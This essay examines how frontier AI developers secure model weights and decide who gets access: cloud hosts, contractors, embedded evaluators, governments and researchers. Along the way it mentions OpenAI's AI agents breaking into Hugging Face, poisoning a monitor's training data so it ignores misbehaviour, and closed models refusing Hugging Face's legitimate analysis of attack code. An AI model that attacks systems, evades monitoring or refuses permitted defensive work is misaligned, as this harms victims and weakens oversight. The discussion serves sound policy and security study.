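If all four steps are right, Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The first depends on how one reads the policy, and the second is a reasonable inference from where the companies sell Claude. The last two are Habryka's judgement of how data centres work, based on some familiarity with security and conversations with specialists.

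Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment without exception, including its cloud partners' environments. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support. Clinton replied that the May change addressed the concern. Habryka took him to mean that the hosts' staff count as insiders, in which case Anthropic had not promised to stop those with access to the machines.

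Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was outside the policy. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, and said that at the current level of AI his main concern was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" so broadly. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100.

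Karnofsky then explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to access to the systems instead. On this reading, the policy does not exclude a technician who can open a server cabinet but has no permission to use the weights, so Anthropic has to be highly protected against that technician. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met this standard, though he did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to meet it.

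The main question then was whether a host's staff could get the weights if they tried. Another participant said they could not, citing Amazon's Nitro system. Amazon designed Nitro so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have long found ways in. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what a data centre would need to withstand physical attacks, which he took as a sign that current ones fall short.

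Nitro protects well against a rogue technician but less well against executives, who were Habryka's concern, because Amazon designs and updates the system itself. NCC Group's finding also doesn't cover Google or Microsoft, and Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were the least secure of the three.

Habryka did not think a theft was likely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, put it near zero because a theft would be a serious crime and discovery would cost the company far more than it could gain. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's value depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude would raise its chance of having one by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would be

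0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3% of the company's value.

With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable only if discovery cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. The loss could be that small, but the executives would also risk prison and have to trust everyone involved to keep quiet.

Karnofsky is probably right that a theft by a host would do little to help terrorists, since a cloud company would have strong reasons to keep the weights to itself. The theft would matter more for the race between developers, because Google and Microsoft build competing models. Habryka has the better case on the policy's wording, because Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would stop, and its hosts are among the companies with the most to gain from its weights. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer. According to thezvi, Anthropic now recommends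 that the whole industry protect weights even against malicious insiders with high-level access, although its own protections remain at ASL-3.

### Who answers for a partner's failure

On paper, the developer is responsible for the security of weights that a partner hosts. A clause of Anthropic's policy, quoted in the same discussion, requires the company to document how its models meet the standard even when they run in a partner's environment. But Anthropic can't easily see what happens there. Habryka thinks the company is unlikely to have cameras in its hosts' data centres or entry logs that a host could not alter. Anthropic therefore depends on its hosts for information about whether the weights are secure.

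A contract can make a partner share responsibility for security by requiring it to screen staff, report a breach within hours and let the developer inspect its systems, with penalties if it doesn't. This works reasonably well when the partner can only use the model, because the developer can close the account and search the logs afterward. It works less well when the partner hosts the model, because a host that loses the weights can pay compensation but can't get the copy back. People harmed by the stolen model also have no contract with either company. A developer that needs a host's chips is in a poor position to demand strict terms.

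Audits are useful only if they cover the right systems. Anthropic's biggest known failure with partners was missing classifiers on contractors' platforms, which it had not thought to assess. The test prompts it already sends through Amazon's and Google's services would probably have revealed the problem within days of the first release. Developers could list every route by which people reach a model and run such a test on each.

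Outsiders might also notice what Anthropic has missed. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports. According to The Next Web, it did not request one for the August report. Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. No other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic handles its partners worse than its competitors do or is just more open about it.

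Hardware protection reduces how much a developer has to trust a host. Confidential computing keeps the weights unreadable even to the person who runs the machine, so a dishonest technician would have to defeat the chip itself to read them. The developer would still have to trust whoever designed the chip and whoever can update its software. If the host does both, an outside firm should check each important update, since a review of the earlier design doesn't cover later changes.

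Sealed hardware would not have prevented either contractor incident. A server with perfectly protected weights still responds to anyone with a valid key, and it doesn't detect that someone has switched off a classifier by mistake. To reduce those risks, a developer has to give out fewer keys, make them expire quickly and limit each one to the models its holder needs. Contractors hired to rate one model's answers did not need a key that also worked for Mythos Preview.

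## Who should get access, and who decides

A developer that gives few people access to its model can protect it more easily, but then few people can find out whether the model is safe. People who defend hospitals, banks and software companies also need models about as good as the ones attackers will use. Somebody has to decide which of these people get access, and how much.

### Using a model without being able to copy it

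In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) noted that a model is both a file, which people can copy, and a tool, which does work when a computer runs it. He proposed structured access, which lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild it. He compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms.

Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and how often. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from altering the model or building an unrestricted version. Protecting the weights from theft is one of these controls, so structured access depends on it.

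Open release gives up both kinds of control. Full secrecy keeps both but prevents anyone outside the company from benefiting from the model or checking it. Publishing only part of a model doesn't solve the problem either. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run it or found replacement code online and could use the full model. Shevlane concluded that a developer can't separate good uses from bad ones by choosing which parts of the design to reveal.

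He also suggested limiting how many requests each user could send, to make it harder to train a copy on the model's answers. The distillation campaigns of 2026 showed that this limit is weak when one company can open thousands of fake accounts.

### How much evaluators need to see

The safest way to give independent evaluators access is to let them query the finished model, as a customer would. For a while, they seem to have had little more than that. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an AI Lab Watch blog post, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, in the first half of 2023, but afterward appeared to have no special access.

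Testing a finished model misses many risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught them. Much of the risk also depends on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which an evaluator can't learn by sending the model questions.

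On September 18, more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. The signatories want them to be able to speak privately with staff and to have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to customers' data. They also want evaluators to control their own reports, to be safe from retaliation, and to take no payment that depends on what they find.

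Embedding evaluators in an AI company creates more insiders whom a spy agency could bribe or hack, which is the security argument against it. But evaluators can read training records, question staff and test a model without holding a copy of the weights. If they work on the company's computers in its offices, a few of them add little to the risk that its own employees already pose. Secrets that fit in memory are harder to protect, and an evaluator who studies how a company trains its models will learn some.

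Deep access also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will judge a model's safety correctly. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about how a model behaves in other settings. Logs of real use should help, because evaluators would not have to infer everything from artificial tests.

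### What the companies promised and delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

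SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has good reason to check the report for dangerous details, but requiring approval for the whole report also lets it withhold an unfavorable conclusion.

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety risks. Transluce published its access terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and wrote that they were "not comparable" to employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length.

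| Arrangement | Team and time | What the evaluator can reach | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | No access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
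| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

Security justifies some of OpenAI's conditions. The company screens Transluce's staff and supplies the devices they use on site, as it might for new employees. It also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for flaws that attackers could use, as long as it has a time limit.

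The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because OpenAI attributed the July incident mainly to an internal research model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will read them, but the public will not learn what Transluce found in this kind of model.

OpenAI also influences whom the evaluators hear from. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages probably contain valuable technical secrets, which is a reason to restrict access, but assessors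 could also learn from them what worries the staff.

The choice of people on the approved list affects what assessors can learn. Suppose that ten of a company's 500 employees know about a problem. If the company chose 20 people to interview at random, the chance that at least one of them knew would be about 34%. If it chose people it expected to be reassuring, the chance could be close to zero. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others, which helps if they already know whom to ask for.

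Staff may also be afraid to talk. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, a company that wants candid interviews needs to tell its employees exactly what they may say to an evaluator.

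Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems fair. The programme still improves on the investigation of the July incident, when outside researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Even short visits can be productive. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found a number of new weaknesses.

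### What the public gets to see

METR's access at Anthropic soon led to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

METR had worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. It could say in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The two reports cover different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but deeper access could plausibly lead evaluators to more evidence that a company wants to keep secret.

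Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sound in principle, since a rival could use one good technique in every later model. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full version and say whether it agrees with METR's conclusion, without publishing the secrets.

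This makes the evaluators' independence more important. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. The forum's signatories oppose evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

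Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that non-profit evaluators are not very independent either. They share staff and board members, many grew with funding from donors worried about AI catastrophe, and some of their leaders used to work for AI companies. These ties could bias them in opposite directions, since the donors might favour alarming findings and former colleagues might favour reassuring ones. Using evaluators with different funders would help more than looking for one with no ties.

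### Companies that repair widely used software

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations time to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI restricts the strongest hacking features of GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons.

Such programmes can help far more people than they give access to. If the maker of a web browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, even without access to the model. So it makes sense to start with organisations that can quickly fix software many others depend on.

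It is hard to decide how many partners to admit. Smaller companies and volunteers also write software that hospitals and power stations use, and a company left out may lose customers to a competitor that was let in. But each new partner is another way for the model to leak. With the invented 2% yearly risk per partner used earlier, doubling the number of partners from 50 to 100 would raise the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 64% to 87%.

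A developer could help some of those left out without giving them access. Shevlane describes how DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about the structure of COVID-19 proteins before it had built a way for them to use the model. Similarly, a developer could run its model on a volunteer project's code and send the volunteers a list of flaws. This works best when the code is public, because companies may not want to hand over private code. The developer would also have to guard the list, which would be almost as useful to an attacker as the model.

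### When closed models refused to help Hugging Face

Investigators often take an attacker's code apart to see how it works. When Hugging Face tried this after the July attack, the guardrails on closed models misclassified the work as an attack, as CBS News reported, and the company turned to open-weight models.

A request to explain a piece of attack code can look the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it, so the developer needs to know something about the sender to tell them apart. Suppose that 1,000 such requests arrive, 980 from defenders and 20 from attackers. Answering all of them does more good than harm as long as helping an attacker does less than 49 times as much harm as helping a defender does good. If identity checks let through 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, the model answers 882 defenders and one attacker, and that limit rises to 882 times.

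Checks like these would still turn away 98 defenders, and a company under attack has no time to apply. The vetting has to happen beforehand, with someone on call for organisations that never applied. Hugging Face is well known and would be easy to verify, but a small hospital with one computer technician might not know the programme exists.

The Hugging Face case supports the companies that cited defenders' needs in their July letter against a ban on open weights. Amodei disagreed with the letter's wider claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, as Anthropic sells closed models and several signatories sell chips or computing services to people who run open ones.

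However, the letter's argument has a gap, because defenders' need for capable models doesn't mean everyone needs the weights. Vetted access to a closed model would meet the same need if it worked in an emergency and did not depend entirely on one company's goodwill. In this case, the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, so if OpenAI had also owned the only capable models, the victim would have had to ask the company responsible for the attack to help investigate it.

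Hugging Face may soon get a different kind of access. Anthropic said in October that it was in early talks for Hugging Face to work as an evaluator.

### Governments, including those left out

Governments have a strong claim to examine models. They know things about weapons that private evaluators are not allowed to know, and they can pay their own staff, so they don't have to depend on the companies. Their testers can also be highly skilled, as AISI's quick progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 suggests.

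A government that tests a model may also want to use it. If a test reveals an unknown vulnerability in a common operating system, the safety institute will want the vendor to fix it, while the country's intelligence services may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Making the institute separate from those services, with a duty to report flaws to whoever can fix them, would reduce this conflict. The institute could do most of its work through the developer's interface, without holding a copy of the weights that its government might later use for other purposes.

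Hospitals in countries without an agreement run the same software and face the same criminals, but officials there can't test the closed models that will shape cyberattacks. They can test open-weight models, as the UK and US institutes did with Kimi K3, but these reach the same abilities some months after the best closed models. A government that expects no help from American companies also has more reason to rely on Chinese open-weight models, or to steal the closed ones.

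Giving every government access would be reckless, since states are the most capable of stealing the model and some would use it against their own citizens. Shevlane thinks structured access could deny AI to governments that want it for political repression. Excluding governments on that basis is better than relying on alliances alone, which could admit repressive allies and exclude harmless non-aligned countries. For most countries, though, access to the model matters less than the early warnings, test results and fixes that come from it. These could be shared with many governments, including some that nobody would trust with the model.

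### Academic researchers and rival developers

Academic researchers outnumber professional evaluators, and many have no commercial tie to a developer. They publish their methods, which others can then check. The practical case against giving them access is that a developer can't supervise thousands of people as closely as it supervises six, and that university computers are often easy to break into.

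Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a program that examines the model's inner workings, which the developer would run, returning only the results. If each run returned at most 1 megabyte, copying a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 865,000 runs, or around 54,000 if the thief could compress the weights 16-fold. The arrangement protects the weights well but the developer's techniques less well, because a single result may reveal how a model works. It also lets the developer see every program before running it and reject any it finds awkward.

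Open-weight models already meet many academic needs. A researcher can examine their internals to learn how refusals work without asking permission. But studying Kimi K3 won't show whether a particular Claude model deceives its users. The signatories of the forum's letter also want companies to give independent researchers more access, and they don't regard embedded evaluators as a substitute.

Rival developers are unusual evaluators because they have great expertise, plenty of computing power and a motive to find flaws. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025 for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse. Each company used its own tests, and both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model for the testing.

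Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worryingly in some tests, especially on misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models followed the order of priority among their instructions but were less good at resisting jailbreaks. The exchange was a serious test, since each company published faults in the other's models. But both companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared.

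Testing by rivals would be hard to extend to secret models. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, so it is unlikely to show a competitor the redacted evidence. A rival with wide access could also distil the model, or time its criticism to hurt a product launch. Rivals are best suited to testing released models through an interface, with a limit on the number of requests and an agreement to publish whatever they find.

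### Does controlled access concentrate power?

If a few companies hold the most capable models and choose who may use them, they gain power over everyone who needs one. A company could favour its business partners, refuse a critic, or withdraw access from a competitor. If a government makes those choices, it could reward loyal companies or friendly states. The owner of a model always has access to it, whatever rules apply to everyone else.

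Shevlane anticipated part of this objection. He argued that open release gives people the freedom to use a model as they like but no say in how others use it. A town that wants to ban face recognition gains nothing if every resident can run the software. He also doubted that wide availability helps the weak most. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal right to arrest people. Likewise, employees can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

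His argument works for tools that need authority to be useful, but less well for defensive ones. Hugging Face had no special authority in July, but a model that anyone could download gave it an ability it couldn't get from the closed models. Even if open release doesn't spread power evenly, closed access may still do harm.

Companies can reduce the danger by publishing their criteria, so that a refused organisation knows which condition it failed, and by letting it appeal to someone who does not report to the sales department. OpenAI already has a similar arrangement with Transluce, under which disputes over access or redactions can go to the board's safety committee. Outside auditors could then compare who applied with who got access, and would notice, for example, if cloud customers were always approved.

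Some criteria will have to stay partly secret, because an applicant who knows exactly what the checks look for can fake it. A company can still publish its conditions for access while keeping its fraud detection methods secret, as banks do.

Rules on customer access don't limit how a developer uses its own model. A company that keeps its most capable model for internal research, as Anthropic does with Model 2, still gets the full benefit of it. Evaluators embedded in the company can see this use, but stopping it would take shared control, such as a rule that the company needs an outside body's consent before it uses a model above a certain level of ability. That would be a much larger concession than any company has made so far.

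### The developer, a state or a joint body

At present the developer mostly decides. It knows the model best and can act fastest. Anthropic, for example, cut off contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning that they had it. The developer can also adjust the rules as it learns how people misuse a model. But it earns money from access, has a reputation to protect, and chooses its own examiners. OpenAI set quite different terms for each of its four assessors. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September changed little, because the commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator was voluntary.

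A government has more legitimacy than a company, at least in a democracy. Shevlane compares government rules on access to laws against selling alcohol to children, which shops apply but do not write. A government can draw on secret intelligence about attackers, give refused applicants a hearing, and hold every company to one standard, so that none can win customers by being lax. But it can also act bluntly. If a US export-control directive did cause the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, one government's order took the models away from users abroad who had no vote in the US and no way to appeal. Governments are also slower than companies, and some of their agencies are among the applicants for access.

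Shevlane also imagined a joint body that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. It would suit universities and small companies that can't run such a service themselves. It could also include countries that build no frontier models but are affected by them. But a common host would be a security mistake for frontier models, because a thief could take every company's weights in one break-in. The body could instead decide who qualifies for access while each developer keeps its own weights and runs its own servers.

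A body that decides who gets access would need the power to enforce its decisions, and none has that power yet. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for how evaluators should work, but it can't make a company give anyone access. If developers ran the body together, they could use it to keep out new competitors. If governments ran it, a dispute between two of them could block urgent decisions.

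Different bodies can make different decisions about access. A developer has to be able to close a suspicious account at once, and a committee would be too slow to do this. A government or joint body is better placed to decide which model abilities require vetting, what applicants must show, and who hears appeals, because those decisions can wait a few weeks and affect people who are not the developer's customers.

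Developers should give up the choice of evaluators before any other decision about access. Doing so would do little to slow them down or weaken their security, since they could still reject anyone who failed a background check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. An evaluator who depends on the company for the next invitation is in a weak position to insist that it take the findings into account.

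## What strict security costs, and who can require it

Strict security slows down everyone who works with a model, including the people who check whether it is safe. A developer that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't. Most of the people a theft would harm have no say in the choice.

### How security slows safety research

Much safety work consists of experiments on the most capable model a company has. Researchers retrain the model to see whether an unwanted behavior disappears, or give it a chance to cheat and check whether a monitoring system detects it. A smaller model is often a poor substitute because it may lack the ability that causes the problem. But the most capable model is also the most worth stealing, so a strict security team would want very few people to have access to it.

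Strict security slows research partly by making people wait for permission. A researcher who runs two-day experiments one after another completes 30 in 60 working days. If every experiment needs an approval that takes another day, the number falls to 20. If only one in ten needs approval, the researcher still completes 28. The delay therefore depends on how much work people can do without approval, through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

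Strict security would hinder some kinds of research more than others. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside it, produces large files of measurements. A company that limits outgoing data may not let researchers take those files out of the secure network, because the files could reveal something about the weights. Researchers may also have to work without the best model's help if the company doesn't trust it inside that network.

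Strict security may hinder safety teams more than teams that make models more capable. Engineers can try many training techniques on small models first, but testing whether the newest model deceives its users requires access to that model. Nobody has measured the difference, and it probably varies a lot between projects.

RAND's highest security level also restricts whose software a company can use. AI researchers rely on many free tools, including some that one person maintains in their spare time. A company could write its own replacements, but flaws tend to survive longer in a program with few users because fewer people come across them. The company might pay a lot for software that is easier to attack, at least until AI systems get good enough to find most of the flaws.

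Sabotage requires separate precautions, because stopping theft doesn't prevent it. Experimental results are usually small files, so researchers can work with tight limits on what leaves the network, but they need to bring in huge amounts of data. An attacker who can't copy a model could still slip corrupted examples into its monitor's training data, so that the monitor ignores certain kinds of misbehaviour. Inspecting all the incoming data would slow research further.

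Outside researchers would face new costs too. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals to governments, recommends that anyone who gets a model with reduced safeguards be required to protect that access in proportion to the danger. The requirement is sensible after the incidents with contractors, but a university group or a small non-profit might not be able to afford it. Fewer organisations would then be able to check the companies' claims.

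### Making protection cheaper

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies to people who think that nobody can protect AI from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of their case, and agrees that a company can't adopt a measure that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a competitor.

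His answer is to give up on keeping most techniques secret and concentrate on protecting the weights of the few models that matter most. Most work could continue through a controlled interface, and the company could decide for each model how much convenience to give up.

Brundage points to other things that people guard closely and still use. Governments protect nuclear weapons from theft but keep them ready to launch. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, protect secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief and that people all over the world depend on every day. Both are easier cases than AI. A secret key is tiny, and the device that holds it performs a few simple operations, while a large model runs across many chips and has to answer almost any request.

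He also thinks companies should not each have to solve the problem alone. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for confidential computing that works with full-sized models. They could also fund free, well-documented software that lets staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. If such software cost $200 million to develop, five companies working separately would spend $1 billion in total. If they shared the work, each would spend $40 million, plus the cost of adapting the software to its own machines.

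Companies can't share the delays in the same way, so if approvals set research back by a month, each of the five loses the full month. Better tools might shorten the delay to a week, though, and no company would fall behind the others if all five adopted the tools at about the same time.

### Why a company may not pay for enough security

Brundage notes that a hacked company may lose nothing if the public never finds out, even if the theft harms its users and national security. Suppose, for illustration, that better security would cut the risk of theft from 20% to 10%, and that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. The expected benefit is a tenth of each sum, or $0.2 billion for the company and $1.8 billion for everyone else. If the security costs $0.5 billion, the company loses money by buying it, although the total benefit is four times the cost.

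Suppose $0.4 billion of that cost is sales lost to competitors that did not slow down. If every company had to take the same measures, those customers would have no reason to leave, and the cost would fall to $0.1 billion. The company would then gain from the security even if it cared only about its own losses. A common rule can therefore make a measure worthwhile for companies that would reject it if acting alone.

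One company's effort also does little for the public when other companies have equally dangerous models. If four companies each have a 20% chance of losing their weights, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

If one company cuts its risk to 5%, the chance that at least one of the four has its model stolen falls only to 51%. If all four do, it falls to 19%. The first company's effort achieves even less if the thief switches to another company, but much more if the first company's model is far ahead of the rest, because there is then no equivalent to steal.

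### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised stronger safeguards, including stronger protection of the weights, if a model reached certain dangerous abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required measures in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security.

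Anthropic had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards, encourage competitors to make similar promises, and help persuade governments to act. It now thinks the first two largely happened. The company built its classifiers to meet the policy's requirements, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the US government moved slowly, and Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, which made it harder to convince others to act.

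| Version | Change that affected security |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Introduced the conditional promises |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with intended outcomes, and dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models from distillation |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Made protection against states a recommendation for the whole industry |

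Anthropic said it made the 2025 change, which later figured in the dispute over cloud hosts, because its main worry was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause that, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk.

The February 2026 change was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It recommends that all frontier developers have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to carry out ambitious security research.

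Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

As an example of what one company can't do alone, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. That judgment is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason not to promise SL4, the level in Anthropic's own recommendations, because RAND did not call SL4 impossible. SL4 would still be expensive and depend partly on confidential computing.

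Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. One is when it has a model that can greatly speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will hold back until it can do the same. The second promise will be hard to trigger because companies keep the details of their security secret. Outside inspections with published ratings would make that evidence easier to get.

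The old promise was also less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its own safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous abilities without equivalent protections, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The new version makes that exception its starting point. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not oblige it to pause.

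The new policy did add a useful requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and say where its protections fall short of its recommendations. Much of what outsiders know about the contractors' access and the limits of ASL-3 comes from the August report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both the risk reports and the commitments that depend on competitors.

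### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise considerably more by copying their peers. The scores measure what companies have written, not how well they protect their weights, and Anthropic's score appears to be based mostly on its policy before version 3.0.

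The researchers scored companies on whether they state how well protected their model weights must be at each level of model ability. Google DeepMind scored 75% because it names RAND security levels and explains its choices. OpenAI scored 10% because it does not say what level of protection would be enough. The researchers also scored the security measures that companies describe. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, and named the encryption standards it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 40%, while xAI scored zero because it said only that it had appropriate standards.

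| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target for security | ASL-3 for itself, roughly SL4 for the industry | None that outsiders could measure | RAND levels, worded as recommendations |
| Outside checks | A yearly review of procedures, and outside review of some risk reports | Independent security audits for models with "High" abilities | No firm commitment |
| If protection is inadequate | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Halt development at "Critical" abilities | No clear commitment to halt |

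OpenAI has changed its promises too. In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it promised to tailor security to models with high or critical risk so that nobody could copy them out of its systems. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before release for models at the High level of ability, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. This makes sense for theft, because a model can be stolen before it is released. But according to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI described its security measures in detail only for the High level.

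OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI therefore had a model that might need its strictest protection before it had told the public what that protection would be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

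AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version for revealing too little. It said OpenAI should publish audits or at least the results of test attacks, report security incidents, and say which attackers it expected to stop. These requests are reasonable. An audit that only the company sees may improve its security, but it gives a government or a competitor no reason to trust the company.

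Google DeepMind's targets are clearer, but the company has given itself more discretion in other ways. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. The new version also replaces the names of three internal councils with a vague reference to an appropriate governance function. The company gave no clear reason for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length.

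OpenAI and Anthropic also have clauses that let them consider competitors' safeguards when setting their own. If one company lowers its protection, the others can cite that as a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed standards could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both concerns are legitimate, and a standard that binds every company would address them.

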